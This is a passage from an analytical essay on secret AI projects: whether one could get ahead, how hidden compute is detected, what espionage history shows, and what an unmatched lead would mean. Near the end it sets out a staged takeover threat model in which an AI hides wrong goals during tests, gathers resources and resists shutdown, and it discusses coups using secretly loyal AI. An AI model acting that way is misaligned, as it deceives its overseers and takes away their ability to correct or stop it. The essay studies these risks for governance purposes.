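The calculation so far is for a project with as many chips as its rivals, but a project that hides its existence would probably have far fewer. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when developers openly use about 100 million for AI research, or 200 times as many.

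How much that slows the hidden project depends on how research speed grows with compute. If speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Cotra's model, the hidden project runs at √0.005, or about 7%, of the open speed. If speed grows only with the fourth root, so chips matter less, it runs at about 27%. A six-month head start would then last about six and a half months in the first case and about eight in the second.

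These numbers are illustrative, and the two exponents are assumptions. The scenario is the AI Futures Project's recommendation for how governments should delay superintelligence until 2040, and its hidden project breaks an international agreement under which other developers share their research. Treating those developers as a single pool of 100 million chips depends on that sharing. If five rivals instead had 20 million chips each and shared nothing, the hidden project would still fall behind, working at about 16% of the speed of any one of them under the square-root rule and 40% under the fourth-root rule.

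The calculation may also overestimate the hidden project's speed, because it assumes that both sides have the same amount of labour. AIs that do research run on chips, so a project with fewer chips can run fewer of these AIs. If AI did all the research, and compute and labour mattered equally, research speed would be proportional to compute, and the hidden project would work at 0.5% of the open side's speed.

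A secret project could make up some of the difference by reading what open developers publish. At 7% of their speed, it would have to obtain the other 93% of their progress, without delay, just to keep level. Companies that guard their methods publish far less than that, so the project would have to steal the rest. Even if it had every method, it would have to train its models on far fewer chips. With a two-hundredth of its rivals' training compute, it would need methods 200 times as efficient to match their best model.

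A discovery on that scale would upset the calculation, but rivals with more chips would gain more from it once they had it.

### Customers, money and staff

An AI company can spend the money it earns from customers on more chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. A secret project has no such income. A state can fund it with taxes instead, but would have to raise the project's budget very quickly to keep up, and legislators would ask why it was rising.

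Customers also show a company where its models fail. Millions of people give the models tasks that test designers would not have thought of, and the company can use what it learns to improve the next model. A project that serves only its own staff sees a narrow range of tasks. This matters least if the project wants an AI that does AI research, because its staff do that work themselves and can try the AI on it.

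A secret project can't advertise, and few of the best researchers would want to join because they couldn't publish. AI agents could partly make up for the shortage of staff. OpenAI surveyed 101 people and found that the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months' access to the best agents. But agents would help a short-staffed project catch up only if they were as good as its rivals' agents, and the project would have to build them or get them from the companies it is trying to beat.

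Running the agents is affordable for now. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and at that rate 300 researchers would use $720,000 worth a day. But Emberson finds, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that the value of this use has recently been growing very fast. After six more doublings, they would use $46 million worth a day. The growth may slow long before then, but if it doesn't, how much research a project's agents can do will depend on its supply of chips.

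### How quickly followers catch up

AI developers have seldom kept a clear lead for long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival matched it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus about a year later. OpenAI's next major advance was o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which it previewed in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed similarly on many mathematics and coding tests.

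These intervals start when the public could first use each model. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so its real lead over Anthropic was closer to nineteen months. A project that never releases its model also makes it harder for others to catch up. They can't study the model's answers or train their own models on them, and they may not know which research worked. The history of released models therefore underestimates how long a hidden lead would last.

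The companies seem to be close together in 2026 even in what they do not release. The times that follow from Naam's figures, nine minutes for Google and twelve for OpenAI, differ little, although the two companies' researchers give their agents different tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI also made their cryptography discoveries separately at about the same time, which would be unlikely if one company had been years ahead of the other.

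The early leader in products has not kept its position either. Todd found that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising and might soon be more than half. Revenue is a poor measure of ability, but it pays for the chips that later progress depends on.

Automated research could break this pattern. If AI advances more each month than it used to, a follower three months behind in 2027 could be further behind in ability than one a year behind in 2023. It would still reach the leader's current level in three months, unless the leader did something to stop it.

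### What each kind of project could do

A defence or intelligence agency working alone is unlikely to get ahead. It would start behind the companies, with fewer chips and fewer people who know how to build the best models. It could still win if it found a far more efficient method and its rivals did not. Retraining a company's model on secret data might give the agency the best system for spying or hacking, but it would need each new model from the company to keep up in AI generally.

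A frightened government has a better chance if it is willing to take over what its companies have built. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would gain it about a year. Pooling would also leave it with no domestic rivals, and its lead over a foreign rival could last as long as that rival was short of chips. But the companies would notice the takeover, so the government could hope to hide only what the project had achieved.

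A leading company is the most likely of the three to get ahead in secret, because it only needs to hide its latest results. Evidence from 2026 suggests it might get several months or perhaps a year ahead by using unreleased models for research. It would struggle to stay ahead for much longer, since its rivals' AI is speeding up their research too. It could get several years ahead only if its rivals missed out on most of that speed-up, or if it used its early advantage to stop them.

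## Could such a project stay hidden?

A project the size of the leading companies' projects probably could not hide its existence from foreign intelligence agencies, because it would need too many chips, too much electricity and too many people. A project with a few tens of thousands of chips might stay hidden. A well-known company can more easily hide its latest results, at least for several months.

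### How outsiders find a large computing site

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Because there are so few suppliers, analysts can estimate how many chips exist and look for their owners in sales records and company documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines how governments could enforce an agreement to limit AI, reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to their owners this way.

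Someone can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The researchers had traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though they had looked just for large sites.

Of the other 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million are in the count for China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site. A project could reach that limit only by owning all the missing chips and keeping them in one place.

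Chips also produce heat, so a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, needs large cooling equipment. The building can be small, at around 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level.

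Satellite imagery also requires no cooperation from anyone on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends it as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own.

Electricity records are less useful. Unlike most commercial buildings, AI data centres use about as much power at night as during the day. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock, and there are at least several hundred ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts. An investigator with the records would have a long list of places to check, and a rival government would be unlikely to hand the records over.

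### How large a hidden site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to conceal them. Detection quickly gets harder below that size, where the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

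The lower figure is based on one public study, the satellite test, which shows that 10-megawatt sites can be detected. An intelligence agency with better images might well find smaller ones. The figures for concealed sites are even more uncertain because few people have published research on them. Being unable to rule out a hidden site is not evidence that one exists.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) argues that the seabed is a comparatively unlikely place to hide computing, largely because big training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

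The leading companies' sites are much larger than anything in this range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre by compute, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A hidden site with 100,000 would have about an eleventh of that, but in 100 days it could still do a training run more than ten times the size of GPT-4's. A state could hide enough compute to build a model that would have been the world's best in 2023, but it would be far behind the leading companies of 2026.

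That comparison will get less reassuring as methods improve. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a site small enough to hide will be able to train more dangerous systems.

### What smuggling shows

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

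Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips in cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for allegations that might be false and for undiscovered smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell. The middle figure was 530,000 for the first estimate and 700,000 for the second.

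The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists find between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a middle value of 25%, which it chose partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

These chips went to many buyers, often a few hundred at a time, so no single hidden site has all 660,000. There is no evidence that the Chinese government gathered them for a secret project. Dealers could sell them fairly openly because reselling them is legal in China. Some buyers seem to have made little effort to hide their plans. According to The Decoder, Bloomberg found plans for 39 data centres in western China that would use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, though there was no explanation in the project documents of how the owners would get them.

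The estimate does show that a buyer can get many chips before the government that restricts them finds out. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent servers on to China. So a chip's recorded buyer may no longer have it, and some of the 15.7 million traced chips may now be held by someone else.

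### How much a government could keep back

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI, estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute from inspectors (80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent.

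The number of chips in this range depends on the size of the world's stock. With the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, the range would be about 20,000 to 280,000. The scenario assumes that the stock will grow to around 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million. The scenario's hidden project has 500,000.

American officials could strongly suspect that China was cheating, and act on that suspicion, without having unambiguous evidence. The range also covers only getting the chips. China would still have to run them for years without anyone noticing the heat, the power use or the staff. The forecasters behind the scenario disagreed about hidden projects and remain very unsure of the numbers.

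The estimate also assumes inspections that do not exist yet. Without inspections, a government could probably hide more chips, but it would have less reason to, because no agreement would forbid using them openly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who helped write the scenario, simplifies the estimate to inspectors finding 98.5% of the chips and China hiding the other 1.5%. It adds that a project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is reassuring only if the agreement holds, because the hidden project could copy new methods from open developers, and the plan relies on limiting how many they discover.

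### The people involved

Investigators concentrate on chips because chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with much of a physical footprint. Scher (2026) makes this point in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, but adds that some research needs very few chips. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to find reliably. A hidden team could therefore come up with ideas almost invisibly, but it would be easier to find once it ran the large tests that many of those ideas need.

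Researchers may be easier to track. Scher thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research. An intelligence agency could monitor many of them.

Anyone who knows about the project might also reveal it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying for finding undeclared computing, with satellite images only as a supplement. But they think it is unclear how well any of these methods would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews achieve little if staff can lie convincingly. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial crime. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects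 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Detecting a secret project would be harder if AI systems took over most of the research, since outsiders would have fewer researchers' careers to follow and fewer potential informants.

### A known company with hidden progress

Outsiders know where many of the leading companies' data centres are, but not what runs in them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much. AI companies rent computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms are sometimes secret. A data centre that answers customers' questions also looks much like one that runs AI systems doing research.

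Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI Futures Project's essay on secret AGI, guessed in 2025 that the public hears of a new ability three to nine months late. He gave no data, but at least two cases fit. OpenAI had GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and the public learned of the 2026 cryptography discoveries several months after the government did. Both secrets came out, though, and nobody outside the companies can say how long they keep other secrets.

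METR and the NSA find out sooner than the public, but do not pass on everything they learn.

The same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a nine-month delay would hide as much progress as the company used to make in about 17 months.

Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to extend the delay while they use the system to automate their own research, because they would worry about a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and enemies at home or abroad who might shut the project down. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could automate AI research and reach superintelligence without the public knowing, adds other motives. The company might fear nationalisation, or fear that a foreign state would steal the model and quickly close the gap. Its government might want secrecy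 for military reasons. And if the best model is mainly useful for AI research, the company loses less by not selling it.

### Who might expose it

Investors are one obstacle, because they want to see users and revenue. According to the essay, the company could keep selling older or weaker models, or give a few rich clients, such as trading firms, limited access to better ones. The essay estimates that a secret intelligence explosion would cost very roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, and notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. But OpenAI raised that money because of a famous public product, so the example doesn't show that investors would fund a secret one.

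How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. A company that already has its data centres could move chips from customers to research for a few months without raising new money. Keeping that up for several years would be much harder, especially if its spending kept growing.

A company that holds back its best model may also lose customers to a rival that releases a better one. With rivals so close, a company whose public models fell behind for a year would probably lose business. But if its secret model let it produce small, cheap models that matched its rivals' best, customers might never notice that it was holding anything back.

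Employees are harder to keep quiet. Hundreds of people might know about a sudden acceleration, and the more important the secret, the stronger the case for revealing it. But *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company using AIs as researchers would need to tell fewer people, and that the public might not believe a whistleblower anyway. People have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that an employee's post announcing an intelligence explosion could pass for more hype. A reader objected that the whistleblower could bring proof, such as internal papers or records of the model doing research alone, and the author agreed that this made a credible warning somewhat more likely.

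The essay concludes that a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". That seems fair for a secret kept for several months. Keeping it for years would require investors, customers and staff to cooperate for much longer, while rivals made their own progress.

Kokotajlo wants companies to promise that once their internal models reach certain scores, they will keep a public record of what the best ones can do. He would rather outsiders learn about new abilities this way than from whistleblowers, and they would not need access to the models.

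Foreign spies are the other people likely to discover a secret project, and secrecy can make them more interested. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model that had drawn attention for its skill in cybersecurity. He argued that because China could not try the model, it would have to steal it to find out what the model could do.

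Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese government would probably learn of an American AGI project whether or not the American public did, and compares this with what happened to the Manhattan Project. Governments might see less point in hiding a project if foreign agencies were going to find out anyway. But a company that fears regulators or public anger has reason to hide its project even if foreign spies already know about it.

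### What Soviet spies learned about the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, worried that Congress might cut off the project's money or hold hostile investigations after the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the period's lessons for AI, describes how this worry affected security. Groves's staff hid the project from Germany and Japan, the American public and most politicians, but not from the Soviet Union, then an ally. Groves later told Congress that they had concentrated more on stopping leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal staff. Responsibility for catching spies was also split between the FBI and army intelligence, which disliked each other.

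Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were Soviet spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. The two most important were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Fuchs was a communist who had fled Nazi Germany. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered his help. He thought the Soviet Union would be vulnerable to blackmail if the United States alone had the bomb. American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, years after he had given the Soviets the project's secrets.

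The most valuable secret was the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it starts a chain reaction. Soviet scientists received the design from two separate spies, which helped convince them that it was not an FBI trick. They copied it for their first test, on 29 August 1949. They were short of good uranium ore, so a simpler uranium bomb would have taken them longer.

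Historians disagree about how much time this saved. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean that spying saved two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen material so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Soviet engineers also used a legal source, the Smyth Report, as a general guide. The American government published this official account of the project in August 1945.

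*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds Holloway's estimate believable but calls it a subjective guess. Even a small saving of time may have mattered. In 1950 Stalin agreed to support North Korea's invasion of the South, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

A spy might help a rival AI project more than Fuchs and Hall helped the Soviet Union, because a stolen model is ready to run, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb. Stolen research is more useful to a rival if the leader's advantage comes from a few simple ideas than if it comes mostly from having more chips.

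China has fewer natural sympathisers among leading scientists abroad than the Soviet Union had in the 1940s. But it can appeal to the patriotism of Chinese researchers, put pressure on them or offer money. Private companies also don't have the government's system of security clearances to screen their staff.

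## What would an unmatched lead mean for everyone else?

A company that used its best AI in secret might get several months or perhaps a year ahead. How much that matters to everyone else depends on what the company, or a government that took it over, could do before its rivals caught up.

Bostrom counts a lead as a decisive strategic advantage only if it is large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another set of notes from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes how whoever had this advantage could choose to become a "singleton". A singleton is a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

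This is a very high standard, and a project could grow richer than any rival, or gain the means to devastate a country, and still fall short of it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, and that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Grace adds that AI could do more useful work than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone this advantage, if many people controlled the copies of the AI.

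### The lesson of the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner bases his case for a decisive advantage on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had at most about as many troops, tanks and guns, yet it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors.

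Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two- or three-year lead would put the leader's technology 20 to 30 years ahead, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would put it only five years ahead. He thinks even a few months could be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time, because hacking alone might then shut down a military with older technology.

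The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained soldiers to use them, whereas a project that is 20 years ahead in research still has to build something with it. The coalition also did not gain control of Iraq by winning the battle. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. The United States later spent 20 years fighting in Afghanistan, whose economy was less than a thousandth the size of its own, and left with the Taliban back in power. An all-out effort might have won that war, but the United States was never willing to make one. Superintelligence could make such an effort much cheaper, so a technological lead might still bring control even though it did not in these cases.

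### Would the jump be sudden enough?

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it increased military power very quickly or in a single leap. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

The increase has to be sudden because rivals can respond to a gradual one, either by building their own systems and staying roughly level or by seeing who is going to win and interfering in time. A secret project could meet this condition more easily, since rivals can't respond to progress they don't know about. Several months of steady but hidden work could look to them like a leap when the project used its system. Katzke and Futerman doubt that an American project could hide from China how close it was to AGI, though a known company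 might manage to for a few months.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general objection in Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group can earn more by selling an invention than by keeping it, and because the rest of the world together does research faster than any small group. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be worth $10 trillion a year, still a modest share of the world economy.

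This is less of an obstacle than it was in 2014 because AI budgets have grown so much. A company that spends $200 billion a year, as Amazon planned to in 2026, would need only a fiftyfold increase to reach $10 trillion. That is still a far larger increase than anyone has measured, and a hidden project with a small budget would need one in the thousands. Christiano allowed for one exception. If AI research suddenly became much more valuable than everything else, a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01% to 90%.

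Even the leading country may take years to put a new technology to use. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed warfare slowly because armies needed new equipment, skills and ways of organising themselves. In Katzke and Futerman's summary, a state can stay competitive in such a period without being at the front. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, similarly argued in an interview for OpenAI's study *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on a military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

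Unlike electricity, however, a superintelligence could plan its own adoption. It could design the factories, write the training manuals and operate many of the weapons itself. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories multiplying until the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. But somebody would have to build the first factories, and rivals would see the construction.

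A short lead is most likely to matter through hacking, which needs no factories and can use a new method of attack on the day a project finds it. But hackers may not be able to reach some of the most important targets. LawAI, a research institute, notes in reply to Aschenbrenner that nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them can run on technology from the 1950s. Governments can also disconnect the systems that control these weapons from outside networks.

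### Could AI find the submarines?

Nuclear weapons protect even weak countries from invasion. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from attack. Fearon concludes that a country made enormously rich by AGI would be no more able to conquer a nuclear power than the United States is now.

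An attacker could escape this limit only by destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or by shooting down nearly everything that was launched. Missile submarines are a good test because they are so hard to find. American ones can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting them would be enormously expensive and might well fail.

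Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains how a country with a large lead in AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines. Radar satellites would look for the faint wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of water, where they could find even a stationary submarine in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine until the attacker was ready to destroy all of them within minutes. Pimpale thinks this is physically possible but has so far been too expensive. He expects AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

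A tenfold cut looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and office work take roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Production, launches and materials take the rest, 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut the remaining costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. He expects some of that reduction, since many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them.

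Researchers also disagree about whether the sensors would work. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's noise, would make submarines easier to detect, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. But in *Transparent Oceans*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn that hiding from future detection methods may prove to be an "insuperable" task.

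A forecast about the coming decades depends on how fast research moves. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Three decades of ordinary progress would then take three years, and by 2040 the field would have made a century's worth. Navies cannot replace submarines nearly that fast. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century.

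But faster research cannot overcome physical limits on detection. If a deep submarine's wake is too faint to tell apart from ordinary waves, even a century's worth of progress in wake detection will not help. Researchers would also have to test new sensors at sea, which takes time even if AI designs them in an afternoon.

An attacker who could find submarines would still have to find all of them at once. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of destroying all ten. At 99% each, the chance rises to about 90%, which still leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that a submarine survives and destroys the attacker's cities. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such a strike, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate its chances.

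The defender can also make the problem harder. Fearon suggests decoys, bombs hidden inside the attacker's country, and submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow. Pimpale replies that a country without advanced AI may have to spend more on each new weapon than the leader spends on countering it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million, while the price of the interceptor that stops it falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. However, he forecasts a tenfold fall, which would make the two cost the same.

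A lead of a few months is very unlikely to defeat nuclear deterrence. A lead worth several decades of technology might, if physics allowed and the leader had years to build what it had designed. The leader could not build a network of satellites and underwater drones in secret, so a hidden project would have to come into the open long before it could disarm anyone. Even partial success could be dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that nuclear powers afraid of losing their weapons would take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously, making a mistaken launch more likely.

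### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but this did not let it dominate the world. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin would not agree. He saw that America's allies could easily outvote him.

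One explanation is that the monopoly was too small, since the United States had few bombs at first. A commenter on Grace's notes suggests that the United States could still have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replies that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and would probably have responded to losing a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

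The other explanation is that the Americans held back. The mathematician John von Neumann, and at times the philosopher Bertrand Russell, argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's book, gives three reasons why a state might hold back when a superintelligence would not. People dislike staking everything on an even chance of doubling it. Any large group has to worry that some of its members will turn against the plan. And a nuclear attack would have done terrible human and moral harm. A superintelligence might be willing to gamble, would have no internal factions, and might be able to disarm other countries without killing anyone.

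The last reason also applies to a human leader who commands a superintelligence. A president who would never bomb 20 cities might be tempted to switch off a rival's weapons. But this only matters if the superintelligence can switch them off, which this reason doesn't show.

The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not gain power over their own country, because they had no aircraft and the army took the bombs. But an AI project's staff would have the AI running on their own computers, and it might be able to act without anyone else's help.

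Nuclear weapons deter foreign governments, which have cities to lose, but they do little against an AI system, which has no cities, or against a coup in the country that has the lead. Either could start a catastrophe before anyone was able to disarm a nuclear power.

### If the winner loses control

In the usual account, a project loses control of its AI in stages.

1. The project trains an AI system to pursue goals with little supervision, since such a system is the most useful for research and war.
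2. The system learns the wrong goals. Its developers may have specified them badly, or it may have learned an inaccurate version of goals that they specified well.
3. It behaves well in tests, perhaps because the difference has not mattered yet, or perhaps because it has worked out that its developers would correct it.
4. To keep their lead, the staff give it more of their research to do, including the design of its successors, and check less of the work.
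5. The system acquires computers, money and access to other networks, which are useful for almost any goal, and makes itself hard to switch off.
6. Once it no longer needs people, it pursues its own goals, and people lose control of their future or die.

A project with no lead could also lose control of its AI system, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive lead would make this both worse and more likely. An AI system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. If it became that powerful suddenly, its developers would have little time to replace methods of control that had worked on weaker systems.

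They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that people who want to race because they expect superintelligence to overpower China must accept that it could also overpower the United States. The argument is convincing about how bad loss of control would be. It is less conclusive about how likely that is, because rapid progress makes bad goals harder to correct but does not by itself give an AI system bad goals.

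The AI system might not need better weapons than everyone else. In the same discussion of Bostrom's book, readers compared it with Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Some objected that the conquerors also had many local allies and that European diseases did much of the damage. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI system would have allies too. It might advise one side in a world war between human factions and end up in charge. It could also cause human extinction without ruling anyone, for example in an attack that also destroyed the AI system.

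The size of the lead partly determines what other people could do about an escaped AI. Rivals three months behind would have AI systems nearly as good, which they could use to find the escaped one and defend against it. If they were several years behind in ability, they might have nothing that could help.

An intelligence agency would probably have trained its AI to spy and to break into foreign networks, so an escaped system would have the skills and tools to spread. But agencies are used to keeping their computers isolated, and an agency working alone would have fewer chips for the system to use. Few people outside the agency would understand what had escaped, and its chiefs might hesitate to explain.

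A government that had taken over its country's AI companies would have the most chips and be the most likely to connect its AI to weapons. It would also have the best chance of stopping an escaped system, because it could order power companies to cut off the data centres and could ask other governments for help. That chance would shrink once the armed forces depended on the system for communications.

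A company hiding its best model would run it on both its own computers and rented ones, where the model might write code for products that millions of people use. The model would start without weapons, but if the company lost control of it, the company couldn't order anyone else to switch off a computer. To get help, it would have to admit both that it had lost control and that it had hidden a dangerous model.

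### If a small group keeps control

Suppose instead that the AI does exactly what its owners tell it to. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use such a system to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to run the government, and could fail if enough of them refused. If AI can do their jobs, the plotters no longer need their cooperation.

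Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Somebody could train AI to appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A secret project creates this third situation from the start.

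The three can combine. The head of a project might use its unreleased AI to plan a seizure of power and find out who would resist. Meanwhile, the army and the ministries might adopt the project's systems without knowing that they were secretly loyal to the head. Because AI helps train its successors, later versions could acquire the same loyalty even if most of the staff didn't know about it. When the head moved to seize power, the drones and security systems would obey that one person, and nobody else would have a force to send against them.

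Keeping power would then be easier than it was for earlier dictators. Aschenbrenner describes millions of robot police, AI that assesses every citizen for signs of dissent, and almost perfect lie detection. An army of obedient machines would not mutiny or join a revolution. A dictator's successors often change course, but a ruler could instruct an AI system to keep enforcing the same rules after their own death, so a coup could end in lock-in.

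Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a reason to beat China. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could end the same way. The few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries, and democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence.

However, a lasting dictatorship in one country would not be an existential catastrophe if other countries stayed free and might one day help to end it. To cause one, the rulers would have to control the rest of the world too, and nuclear weapons are as much of an obstacle to them as to anyone else. The world could also become a permanent tyranny without conquest if similar groups took power in every strong country.

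A short lead makes a coup harder. Until machines can do most of an army's work, the plotters need human soldiers to help them, or at least to be too confused to act. A few months of exclusive access might be enough to plan a coup and plant secret loyalties in AI systems, but the plotters would then have to wait for other people to build the drones and adopt those systems. Meanwhile, a rival's AI or a careful inspector might discover what they had done.

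The head of an intelligence agency would have an unusual advantage, because secrecy rules already stop staff from comparing what they know. The agency might also hold damaging information about the politicians who oversee it. But it has few troops, so its head would need help from the army or the president.

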